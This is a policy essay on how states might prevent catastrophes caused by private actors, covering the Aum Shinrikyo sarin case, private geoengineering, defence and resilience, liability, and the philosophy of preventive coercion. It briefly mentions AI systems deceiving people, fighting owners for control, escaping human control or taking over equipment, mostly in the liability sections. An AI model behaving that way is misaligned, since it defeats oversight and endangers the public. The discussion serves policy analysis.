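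In October 1994 a detective disguised as a hiker collected soil near the compound. On 16 November a police laboratory found sarin residue in it. Nine days later the National Police Agency drew up a plan to search the sect's buildings within two or three months. Senior officials discussed the plan for an hour in December and decided it was premature. On New Year's Day a newspaper published the soil results on its front page.

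The delay had several causes. According to *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a 2025 book by the senior police official Takashi Kakimi, commanders feared for the lives of officers who would have to enter a nerve gas plant, and they needed protective clothing from the military. Japan's police are organised by prefecture, and the Tokyo force, which had the men and equipment for a large operation, had no case against the sect in its territory. Police were also reluctant to investigate a religious organisation. Kakimi says the police had too little evidence to arrest suspects in two kidnapping cases on which they meant to base the search.

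Tokyo police got a case to investigate on 28 February, when sect members abducted an employee of a notary office in the city. They planned to raid the sect on 22 March, but it learned of the plan and attacked the subway on 20 March, apparently to disrupt the investigation. Six of the sect's followers belonged to the Tokyo police force, so one of them may have tipped it off. Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025) that the police were "completely behind."

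### Would stronger powers have stopped the attack?

The police raided the sect on 22 March under an ordinary warrant for the notary employee's abduction. They could have investigated it for murder, kidnapping and unlawful confinement long before, and a follower had tipped them off about the Sakamoto family's disappearance. The reviewer of Kakimi's book thinks a determined investigation of that case might have prevented all the later killings. Kakimi himself now says the police could have searched the compound before completing their inquiries. This suggests that better use of existing powers would have been enough to stop the Tokyo attack, and perhaps the one in Matsumoto.

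Some stronger powers would still have helped. Within weeks of the Tokyo attack, the Japanese parliament passed the *Act on Prevention of Bodily Harm by Sarin and Similar Substances* (1995), which made it a crime to produce or possess the gas. If that law had existed in November 1994, the soil sample would have been evidence of a crime, and the police might not have needed to build their search around a kidnapping. A national police force could have avoided the problem of jurisdiction. Neither change would have required monitoring the general population.

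The government then tried to outlaw the sect, but an independent commission refused in January 1997 because it saw no clear danger of future attacks, according to the Cult Education Institute's *Drafts for Aum control bills unveiled*. Parliament responded by passing the *Act on the Control of Organizations* (1999), which allows the state to place an organisation that has committed indiscriminate mass murder under surveillance for up to three years at a time. The organisation must report its members, property and finances every three months, and officials may inspect its buildings. If it shows further signs of danger, they may stop it from using those buildings or accepting gifts for up to six months. Officials must use these powers only to the minimum extent necessary.

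Surveillance of Aum has continued ever since. The government asked for a ninth renewal on 2 November 2026, according to *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求* (2026) on the news site 日本時事新聞. The Act would not have helped in 1994, because it applies only after an organisation has committed or attempted mass murder, and the police could not prove that Aum had until the spring of 1995.

An earlier raid might also have gone wrong. The sect attacked because it expected a search, so if plans for a raid had leaked in December, it could have attacked sooner. Even overwhelming force did not end the danger. The police carried out more than 500 raids and arrested 398 followers between March and September 1995, but on 5 May members still left a hydrogen cyanide device in a lavatory at Shinjuku station. It was found in time, but by one estimate it could have released enough gas to kill at least 10,000 people.

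Still, even the feeble visit in July 1994 may have saved lives. The Senate staff report suggests that the sect dismantled its spray truck for fear that the police would find it. By the time the sect attacked the subway, it no longer had the only delivery system it had tested, and its members used plastic bags and sharpened umbrellas instead.

### Private attempts to change the climate

Aum's members were breaking laws against murder and kidnapping, but entrepreneurs who tried to alter the climate often broke no clear law. Some have tried to fertilise the ocean with iron so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Others release sulphur dioxide high in the atmosphere, where it forms particles that reflect sunlight.

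In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific, west of the Haida Gwaii islands off Canada. A Haida village had financed the project, hoping for more salmon and for carbon credits to sell. The businessman behind it, Russ George, had planned a similar venture near the Galápagos five years earlier. Most people learned of the release only in October, when *The Guardian* reported it. Canadian officials searched the company's offices the following March but apparently never brought charges.

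In 2008, the countries that belong to the treaties on dumping waste at sea agreed that nobody should fertilise the ocean except for legitimate research, but their resolution was not binding. In 2013 they adopted an amendment to one of the treaties, the London Protocol, that would be binding. Two-thirds of the Protocol's parties must accept it before it takes effect, and more than a decade later only a handful had.

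In April 2022, Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, launched two balloons in Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, without asking the government. He then co-founded a company called Make Sunsets to sell "cooling credits". *MIT Technology Review* described the launches that December, and in January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit such experiments. The company launched its next balloons in Nevada a few weeks later.

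American federal law required little more than a report. Under a 1971 statute, anyone who tries to modify the weather must notify the government. The Environmental Protection Agency did not demand information from Make Sunsets until April 2025, three years after the first launches. Some states went further. Tennessee banned the release of chemicals meant to affect temperature, weather or sunlight in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana passed their own bans in 2025. Offenders in Florida can get five years in prison.

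These bans stem partly from the false belief that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals, and they cover much more than solar geoengineering. Florida's also prohibits cloud seeding, an old and fairly harmless technique for producing rain. A balloon company can also leave a state that has a ban as easily as one left Mexico. Governments had hardly any rules for years, and the severe ones that a few now have are poorly targeted.

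The delay did no measurable harm. In 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the Earth by about half a degree. A million balloons with a few grams each would carry a few tonnes. Changing the climate substantially would require a fleet of specialised high-altitude aircraft flying for years, and governments would notice the fleet long before it had much effect.

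A company with more serious plans might seek a government as its customer. Stardust, an Israeli-American start-up developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million in 2025 and says that governments should decide whether to use it. Stopping such a company would be easier for a state than stopping Iseman was for Mexico. But if another state hired the company, the dispute would no longer be about a private actor, and domestic bans would not settle it.

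### Why the state was sometimes in time

The delay between a warning and the first forceful response varied from days to most of a year.

| Case | Warning or first act | Forceful response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Progressive* | Magazine submits the article, February 1979 | Court order, March 1979 | 10 days |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Laboratory finds sarin residue, November 1994 | Raids, March 1995 | 18 weeks |
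| Iron fertilisation | Release, July 2012 | Search of the offices, March 2013 | 8 months |
| Balloons in Mexico | First launches, April 2022 | Ministry announces a ban, January 2023 | 9 months |

Only the court order came before the act the state wanted to prevent. A statute that already allowed courts to stop a violation in advance helped the government in that case, as did the magazine's decision to send officials the article. Mexico had no specific rule, and Iseman told nobody until he had finished. He Jiankui also kept his experiment from the authorities, who punished him only after the births.

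Openness makes a project easier to stop, whether or not it is dangerous. In 2024, University of Washington researchers sprayed sea salt from a decommissioned aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. They had invited the press, and the city halted the work within weeks. Meanwhile, the company Make Sunsets went on launching balloons elsewhere. If states mostly stop the people who announce their plans, careful researchers have a reason to say less. A disclosure requirement therefore needs a penalty for concealment, because otherwise it burdens only those who would have disclosed anyway.

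A chokepoint makes secrecy less useful because the state can monitor the input without knowing about the plan. The chemicals for sarin were a poor chokepoint because most of their buyers had ordinary industrial uses for them. Even so, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, some American companies became suspicious of Aum's orders and refused to sell, while others didn't ask the right questions or didn't care. No American intelligence or law enforcement agency had noticed the sect before the subway attack. A sales clerk may notice a suspicious order that an intelligence service misses, but the state can act on it only if someone is ready to take the clerk's report.

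### Disasters that did not happen

No private nuclear explosion has occurred since 1946, which gives the Atomic Energy Acts the best record of any measure here. But there is no comparable country without the Acts, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed. The record is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the chance of a private nuclear explosion had been 3.7% every year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting through 80 years without one. At that rate, at least one explosion in the next century would be almost certain. Eighty years without an explosion make a high annual risk unlikely, but that outcome would be expected whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a million.

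The subway attack showed that a rich private group could make a chemical weapon in a well-policed country, and that the group's own mistakes limited the deaths as much as anything the police did. No private group has done anything comparable with a nuclear bomb, which is some evidence that nuclear material is better protected than the chemicals were.

Thefts and seizures would be better evidence of how well nuclear controls work than the number of explosions. Since the early 1990s, police in several countries have caught smugglers with weapon-usable uranium, usually in amounts far too small for a bomb. These cases show that material escapes the controls and that police sometimes recover it, but nobody knows how many smugglers they missed.

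## Could defences, liability or better incentives make prohibition unnecessary?

Guards and inspectors can keep enriched uranium scarce, but they could not do the same for a technology that needed only common materials. Several writers would rather make attacks fail, or make companies pay for the risks they take, than forbid dangerous projects. To replace prohibition altogether, such a method would have to work for people who want to cause destruction, people who wrongly believe their projects are safe, and competitors racing each other.

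### Can defence keep up with attack?

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, urges inventors to speed up technologies that protect people, such as air filters, open-source vaccines and secure software, and to prefer designs that don't give more power to a central authority. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

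He imagines an outbreak in 2042 of a disease that might have been five times worse than Covid. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket devices can detect the virus in a single breath. About 60% of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and two months later the disease has disappeared.

Combining partial defences can stop a moderately contagious disease. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, filtration halves that number, and the cautious 60% of the population transmit 60% less. Each case then leads to 0.96 new cases, so the outbreak shrinks even though neither measure cuts transmission by more than half. Police trying to stop attackers have no such margin for failure if one successful attack is enough for a catastrophe. But the same measures would not contain a virus as contagious as measles, because a case that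 would otherwise infect 15 people would still infect about five.

Buterin also prefers defence for a political reason. He thinks free societies thrive where defence is easy, and that people fight until the strongest rules where it is hard. He adds that a central authority may itself be the source of the danger. He notes that research funded by several governments may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

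The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They think people can stay in control of it without drastic new policies. Their main answer to catastrophic risks is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

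Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, explains why they prefer resilience to nonproliferation (keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands). They see no physical bottleneck for AI like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need. The core techniques are well known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Nonproliferation is therefore brittle, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, leaving a society that had relied on it with no other protection.

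In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to stay widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it "must become central". Woollaston reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (2026) that the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit arm, has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI".

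### Cases on both sides

Huemer thinks such efforts will usually fail, because destroying things is easier and cheaper than protecting them. Bostrom makes the weaker claim that defence may lose against some technologies, perhaps permanently, and suggests nuclear weapons as a possible example. History supports Bostrom's claim better than Huemer's.

Software provides the best case for relying on defences. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nobody restricted access to computers in response. Companies improved their browsers and operating systems, repaired flaws faster and paid outsiders to report them. Automated tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and they have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to the systems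 they test.

Smallpox is a more mixed example. Vaccination eradicated it, but only in the late 1970s, about 180 years after Edward Jenner's first vaccine. Countries then stopped vaccinating, so most people alive today would have little protection if somebody rebuilt the virus. Nobody has found a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack.

The need for prohibition seems to depend on whether defenders can copy one remedy to everybody and whether early attacks are mild enough to learn from. Software has usually met both conditions, while nuclear bombs meet neither. Engineered viruses meet the first, because a vaccine can be copied, but the first release might kill millions before anyone had a vaccine.

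Slow adoption is another problem for the resilience argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools, but they concede that attackers don't have to wait. A criminal can use a new hacking tool on the day it appears, while a hospital may need a budget and a contractor before it can install the fix. The delays that may protect jobs therefore also make hospitals easier to attack. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies, and don't expect a smooth transition.

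They also admit that governments have neglected resilience. Building resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with an order. The market probably won't make up for this neglect. Huemer told a reader who suggested it might that preventing extinction is a public good, since whoever prevents it helps billions of people who pay nothing. So most of the money will have to come from taxes or philanthropy.

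Defences have a great advantage over policing because they work even when nobody knows in advance who is dangerous. An air filter removes a virus whether a terrorist released it or a well-meaning laboratory let it escape. Filters and secure software do much less about a race between companies, and the companies may even take larger risks if they think everyone is well protected.

### Getting the defences first

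A defence is of little use if it arrives years after the technology it is meant to counter. Bostrom therefore proposes differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection comes first, or at least soon afterwards. For instance, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium and encourage the monitoring of disease outbreaks.

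Suppose a new technology brings a 1% chance of catastrophe each month until a defence is ready. If the defence comes three years after the technology, the chance of catastrophe in the meantime is about 30%. If researchers finish the defence a year earlier and the technology arrives a year later, the gap is only one year and the chance falls to about 11%.

Scientists often say that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. Bostrom answers that a scientist whose work doesn't speed up a discovery is wasting their time, and that speeding it up by even a month adds a month of risk.

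AI policy researcher Helen Toner applies similar reasoning to AI in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She points out that the best models get more expensive to train each year, while the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls rapidly. If a model that could help a novice make a pathogen cost $1 billion to train, and the cost fell tenfold every year, it would cost $1 million after three years and $10,000 after five. A state trying to prevent access permanently would have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium, until anyone with enough land is a suspect because of the traces in the soil.

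She calls the period before a new ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare. They could stockpile protective equipment, develop broad-spectrum antivirals and help power companies secure their networks. Anthropic created a small buffer of this kind in April 2026, when it gave selected organisations a model with exceptional hacking ability through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that diverted some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The two months between these releases were enough time to repair many known flaws, but not to rebuild a hospital's computer systems.

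Toner is pessimistic about society's ability to adapt if several dangers appear within a few years of each other. She also says that her argument does not cover AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience of bad actors with powerful tools but none of machines more capable than themselves.

Money and willing researchers are enough to develop the protective technologies that Bostrom's principle favours, but delaying dangerous ones means restraining the people who develop them. A funder can refuse to pay for dangerous work, but a rich company can proceed without that money, so some of the delay may have to come from the state. Toner herself favours limited efforts to slow the spread of dangerous abilities. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise recommends adaptation alongside limits on what AI systems can do, not as a substitute for them.

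Some projects can also be hard to assign to one half of the principle. Virologists have made viruses more transmissible to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. A funder might reasonably call that work protective, but it also produces the kind of virus that the public needs protection from.

### Making risk-takers pay

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so no official has to know which ones are best. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to spend money on safety as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected damage. Buterin likes liability because detailed rules go out of date. He gives the example of a 2024 California bill that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million.

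The incentive breaks down when the possible harm is much larger than the company. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion is considering a project with a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

$10 trillion × 1/1,000 = $10 billion

but the firm cannot lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only

$10 billion × 1/1,000 = $10 million

Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Spending $50 million to halve the risk would spare the public $5 billion in expected harm but save the firm only $5 million in expected damages. A firm that cared only about profit would not spend the money.

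Compulsory insurance can partly fix this. An insurer promises to pay what the firm can't, and charges a premium that reflects the risk. A fair premium for full cover would be about $10 billion, so the firm would have to make the project much safer or drop it. But no insurer could sell $10 trillion of cover, because all the world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, have less than a tenth of that in capital. Requiring full cover would therefore amount to a ban. If the law required $100 billion of cover instead, the firm's expected cost would rise from $10 million to about $110 million, which is still only about 1% of the expected harm.

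Governments may deal with this problem by capping liability, as the United States has done for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but their liability is now capped at roughly $16 billion. The Fukushima disaster cost Japan well over $100 billion. If an American accident were as expensive, victims or taxpayers would have to bear the costs above the cap.

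Insurance restrains a mistaken optimist better than ordinary liability does, because the optimist can't ignore a premium based on somebody else's estimate of the danger. But insurers make mistakes too, and a firm will look for the lowest price, which will often come from the insurer that has most underestimated the risk. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, although the insurer at least stands to lose its own money.

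### Damages for disasters that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed another way to deal with judgment-proof AI companies. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from the idea that conduct that could cause a catastrophe will more often cause a small accident, which the company can survive and pay for. A court could then add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the company took, even if it had not been malicious or reckless.

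To give the right incentive, the damages multiplied by the chance of the small accident should equal the expected harm from the catastrophe. Suppose the $10 billion firm's project has a 1-in-20 chance of causing a small accident that does $100 million of harm. The damages would have to be $200 billion, because a twentieth of that is $10 billion, the expected harm from the catastrophe. The firm could not pay this either. Taking everything it owned would bring its expected liability to $500 million, fifty times as much as before but still a twentieth of the expected harm.

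Weil's method works better for smaller risks. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would be $100 million and the damages $2 billion, which the firm could afford.

Hanson suggested a simpler calculation in a 2023 blog post, *Foom Liability*. A developer whose AI did harm H would pay

(M + H) × F^N

Here M is a fixed minimum, F is a number greater than 1, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the incident. The signs include an AI that improves itself, deceives people or fights its owners for control. If M + H were $10 million and F were 4, an incident with no warning signs would cost the developer $10 million, and one with five would cost about $10 billion. A court would only have to count the signs, whereas under Weil's proposal it would have to estimate the probability of something that had never happened.

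Both proposals work only if a small accident comes first. If a laboratory's first serious leak starts a pandemic, there will have been no earlier accident to sue over. Large penalties for near misses also give companies a strong reason to hide them, which would deprive everyone else of the warning. Such penalties also face a constitutional obstacle in the United States, where the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. In the example above, they would be about 2,000 times the compensation.

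### Who should be liable?

Buterin would start by making users liable, because they decide what an AI system does. He hopes this would encourage developers to build tools that respond closely to their users rather than act alone. He argues that most customers have enough money to care about liability and would demand safe products, although some users would be anonymous or too poor to pay. He also considers liability for developers and for businesses that offer their models as a service.

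His most unusual suggestion is to hold people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give every owner of a computer network or biological laboratory a reason to secure it. It would also impose liability on the hospitals and schools that are already struggling to defend themselves, and most of them would be unable to pay the damages.

Liability may deter companies from selling equipment to a person who wants to destroy the world, even though it would not deter him. One of Huemer's readers argued that if gun makers and sellers had to pay for shootings, they would create "the greatest background check system ever" overnight. The companies that received Aum Shinrikyo's orders for chemicals would probably have asked more questions if a mistake could have ruined them. But an attacker may need only one careless or desperate seller, and the threat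 of damages does little to deter a small company that is already close to bankruptcy.

Liability does more to address competition, because it makes recklessness more expensive for every company the courts can reach, much as a penalty does in a two-company race. It does not deter a foreign rival with no assets in the country, and Buterin doubts that it would restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

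Liability also depends on force. If a company refuses to pay damages, a court can freeze its accounts and sell its property. A company that operates without compulsory insurance breaks the law, just as one without a required licence does. Unlike prohibition, though, liability allows a company to go ahead if it is willing to pay.

### Changing what people want

If nobody wanted to destroy civilisation, much of the argument for watching everyone would disappear. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools, and that we therefore care too little about strangers and the distant future. They recommend research into moral enhancement, making people more altruistic and just through education and perhaps drugs or genetic changes. They don't expect this to be enough, and accept that states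 may also need more surveillance.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who cannot be deterred would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, which is discouraging for this approach. Halving a group reduces it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number of people needed to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere within three orders of magnitude, there is about a 10% chance that halving the group takes it below that number. If the range is six orders of magnitude, the chance is 5%.

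The estimate assumes that everyone in the group can and will act. Changing motives helps more when few people have the means to cause a catastrophe and most of those people never would. Among the 1,000 specialists described earlier, halving each one's chance of causing a catastrophe cuts the risk over a century from about 10% to about 5%. Bostrom partly agrees, since he thinks screening the staff of certain laboratories could help while a technology is still hard to use.

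Voluntary moral enhancement also has a selection problem, because the people who want to kill everyone are the least likely to sign up. Compulsory enhancement would require the state to alter the minds of billions of people, nearly all of them harmless, and most of us would find that much worse than a ban on some laboratory equipment. Ćirković makes the more modest proposal of deradicalising people and limiting the influence of totalitarian movements, which would be worth doing even if it did not reduce the risk of extinction.

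It may be easier to change the motives of competitors, because there are fewer of them. Bostrom notes that two nuclear powers would have much less reason to fear a first strike if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In the race model described earlier, halving the enmity between two teams was enough to make both take every precaution. Bostrom is less hopeful about cases where millions of people each gain a little from doing harm. If half of them would now do harm for a gain of 1% of income, doubling their altruism would help only when the gain is between 1% and 2%.

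### What would be left for the state to forbid?

| Method | Destroyers | Mistaken optimists | Competitors | Relation to coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence and resilience | Limits the damage if the defence is ready | Limits accidents too | Little effect on the race | Replaces it for some technologies, reduces the need elsewhere |
| Protective technology first | Shortens the dangerous period | Gives time to find mistakes | Someone must still slow the leaders | Reduces the need, and may require some |
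| Liability and insurance | Works only through suppliers | Insurance helps more than lawsuits | Works within the courts' reach | A milder form of it |
| Changing motives | Weak, except in small groups | Little effect, because they already mean well | Promising if there are few of them | Reduces the need if voluntary |

Of the three, only defence can fully replace prohibition, and only for technologies where it can make attacks tolerable. Societies have dealt with most software flaws this way, and cheap air filters might do the same for some engineered viruses. Even then, governments may have to fund the filters through taxes and require landlords to install them.

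For more dangerous technologies, defences reduce the burden on the police. With eight billion potential attackers, if defences independently defeated 99% of the attacks the police missed, the police could miss one attempt in 800, instead of one in 80,000, for the same level of risk. No police force prevents murder that reliably, but the state could get closer to that standard by controlling a few suppliers of equipment.

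Several measures that their supporters call resilience are lighter forms of coercion applied to different companies. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. If the law makes suppliers do this, the state has moved the burden from AI companies to DNA companies. That may well be sensible, since an attacker needs materials regardless of how he learned to use them.

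Even Buterin has a coercive fallback. The critics he takes most seriously say that superintelligence may be only a few years away, which would leave too little time to build defences. If liability proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI installations, but not home computers, would contain a chip that stopped them unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. The permission would apply to all of these machines or none, so nobody could use it to switch off only a rival's. He thinks such a power would do developers little harm until somebody used it.

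## When is a state justified in forcing people who have not yet harmed anyone?

Using a switch like Buterin's would mean stopping people who have hurt nobody, because of what their work might lead to. States already do this in small ways. They forbid drunk driving, although most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, and they make factory owners put guards on machines before a worker loses a hand. Few people object to such rules, but philosophers defend them for different reasons, which lead to different conclusions when the possible harm is enormous and nobody knows how likely it is.

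### Mill and the sale of poisons

John Stuart Mill's harm principle holds that society may interfere with a person's liberty only to protect others, never merely for that person's own good. The state may act before anyone is hurt, since *On Liberty* (1859) allows interference on the ground of "damage, or probability of damage" to other people. Mill adds that such damage isn't always a sufficient reason. For example, a candidate who wins a competitive examination harms the losers, but Mill doesn't think the law should protect them from that.

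Mill's harm principle gives technology companies less protection than it gives their customers. Mill regards trade as a social act, which society may regulate. He favours free trade because it gives people good, cheap products, and he treats this argument as separate from the one for individual liberty. He says that when a government restricts the sale of a poison, it infringes the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. A firm that makes DNA synthesis machines therefore could not appeal to the harm principle on its own behalf, although a biologist who wanted to buy one could.

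Mill accepts that governments should prevent crimes as well as punish them. But he thinks officials are much more likely to abuse the power to prevent than the power to punish, because almost anything a free person does could make some crime easier. If only murderers bought poison, he thinks the state should ban it. Since poison also has innocent uses, he would require a warning label instead. He opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make honest purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. He prefers a register in which the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quantity and the stated purpose. The law might also require a witness if the buyer has no prescription.

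Suppliers of DNA could keep the same kind of register. But a register prevents murder mainly by making murderers easier to catch, which works because most poisoners want to avoid being caught and can kill only a few people before the police arrive. A register would do little to stop someone who planned to release a pandemic virus and expected to die of it. Mill lets the authorities step in when they see someone "evidently preparing to commit a crime", but a biologist preparing an attack and one preparing a vaccine may order the same materials.

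Mill also opposed limiting the number of pubs to make drinking harder, because this would inconvenience everyone to restrain the few who drank too much. His objection counts against keeping a dangerous technology scarce, even though that looks like one of the gentler ways to prevent a catastrophe. He did accept rules confining the sale of drink to people of known good character, and special restrictions on anyone already convicted of violence while drunk. But he gives no way to decide how bad the abuse must be before inconveniencing everyone is worthwhile. He hardly needed one for pubs, since no drinker could kill a million people, as someone with a destructive technology might.

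Mill's example of an unsafe bridge is more helpful. If a man is about to cross it and there is no time to warn him, an officer may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn him and let him choose, because only he can judge whether the crossing is worth the danger. A developer who accepts a chance of catastrophe imposes that risk on everyone else too, so Mill's reason for leaving the choice to the traveller does not apply.

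### Does a risk violate anyone's rights?

Some philosophers believe that people have natural rights, which nobody may violate even to produce better results. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes these rights as boundaries that others may not cross without consent. Killing someone crosses a boundary, but it is much harder to say whether exposing someone to a one-in-a-million chance of death does.

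Nozick pointed out that a tradition in which stealing even a penny violates rights can't say that a risky act violates a person's rights only when its expected harm to that person is large enough. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone has an expected cost of one cent. Treating that risk like the theft of a penny would mean forbidding a great deal of ordinary life. Nozick concluded that nobody had yet found a satisfactory line between risks that violate rights and risks that don't.

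He considers three ways to treat a risky act. The law could forbid it, allow it if the person pays anyone who gets hurt, or allow it if the person pays everyone who faces the risk. Neither kind of payment is much use against a catastrophe. A company can't compensate people if it has killed everyone, and giving eight billion people $100 each for bearing the risk would cost $800 billion.

Nozick also argues that fear can justify forbidding some acts. Suppose a man tells you that he may break your arm next month, and that he will pay you $2,000 if he does. Even if $2,000 would fully make up for the injury, you would probably spend the month afraid. If he told many people the same thing, those whose arms he never broke would also have been afraid, and they would get nothing. Nozick thinks the public therefore has a legitimate interest in forbidding acts that people would fear even if they knew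 they would be compensated.

A ban on risky acts burdens some people who would never have hurt anyone. Nozick's example is an epileptic who might drive for a lifetime without an accident. Nobody can tell in advance which epileptics will drive safely, and Nozick asks why the safe ones should bear the whole burden of that ignorance. He argues that the state may forbid epileptics to drive only if the people made safer by the ban compensate them for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. If the public values the extra safety less than the epileptics value driving, it won't be willing to pay, and there will be no ban.

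Nozick does not extend this compensation to everyone. He thinks you owe nothing to someone you stop from playing Russian roulette on you, and that neighbours owe nothing to a factory owner they stop from using a cheap but very dangerous process. Losing the right to drive leaves a person worse off than others because almost everyone drives, but a manufacturer that loses its most profitable option and still has other good ones is not disadvantaged in that way. On this view, an AI company could not demand its lost profits if the state stopped a dangerous project, though a person with no other way to earn a living might have a claim. Someone the state detained on a 1% suspicion of plotting to destroy a city, as in Bostrom's example, would surely have one.

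Nozick recognizes that much depends on how one describes an act. Russian roulette can be described as a dangerous form of a normal activity, having fun, and the factory process as a dangerous form of another, earning a living. Similarly, a company could describe training a new AI model as writing software, while its critics describe it as building a superintelligence.

Other libertarians think Nozick conceded too much. The philosopher Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, quotes the economist Murray Rothbard, who argued that if fear of "risky" activities can justify force, "the sky is the limit". Warren agrees, and particularly worries that Nozick allows force against procedures whose risks are unknown. Warren would allow force only against aggression. An armed robber breaking into a house has begun to violate someone's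 rights, whereas known robbers who meet for pizza have only made a robbery more likely.

Warren's line is clearer than Nozick's, but it leaves out the cases that matter most here. He concedes in a footnote that it would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. A virologist who works carelessly with a deadly virus isn't attacking anyone. Warren also notes that natural-rights theorists disagree about whether to make an exception for imminent catastrophe, such as a Professor Evil who can destroy reality by pressing a button, and that Nozick hoped to avoid the question. Even a theorist who allowed the exception would have to stretch "imminent" to cover a research programme that might go wrong in ten years. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a dissertation on Nozick's book, calls the book's treatment of risky acts "radically mistaken" and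 blames the whole approach of deriving a just state from a world without one.

### Risks that people could agree to

Perhaps a risk is acceptable if those who bear it could agree to a rule that allows it. According to Nozick, the legal philosopher Charles Fried argued that people would accept a risk pool, in which each person may impose normal risks of death on the others and lets them do the same. Everyone gains from being able to drive, for example. Nozick replies that the pool is unfair to children who die before they have imposed any risks.

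Research that could cause a catastrophe is a poor fit for the idea of pooled risk, because billions of people share the danger but very few can do the research. The researchers could answer that everyone will benefit from the medicines or machines they produce, but then the bargain depends on who gets those benefits and when. A farmer whose country will receive a new medicine twenty years late has a fairly good reason to reject the bargain.

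The best-known modern theory of this kind is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. On his view, each person's objection to a rule is considered separately, and many small complaints do not add up to a large one. This protects individuals from being sacrificed for the convenience of many others, but it has a strange result for catastrophes. Suppose a project has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. Before it starts, each person can complain only of a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, which is slightly less than the average American's chance of dying on the roads in a year. A patient whom the project might cure has a stronger complaint against a ban. If complaints cannot be added together, the project seems permissible.

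A contractualist could instead consider the complaints of the people who actually die. That rules out the project if it goes wrong, but it might also rule out driving, since driving is certain to kill somebody and no driver's convenience matters as much as that person's life. Unless the number of victims matters, it is hard to explain why people may drive but may not risk human extinction.

### Counting only people alive today

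Cost-benefit analysis adds up what contractualists keep apart. A 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone alive amounts to

8 billion × 1/10,000 = 800,000 expected deaths

without counting anybody who has not yet been born. The American judge Richard Posner applied this kind of reasoning to extreme risks in *Catastrophe* (2004). One of his methods is to run the calculation backwards. Suppose a government spends $4 million a year to prevent a disaster that would cost $600 trillion. If that is the right amount, the spending must reduce the annual probability of the disaster by about one in 150 million. Anyone who thinks it would reduce the probability by much more should want the government to spend more.

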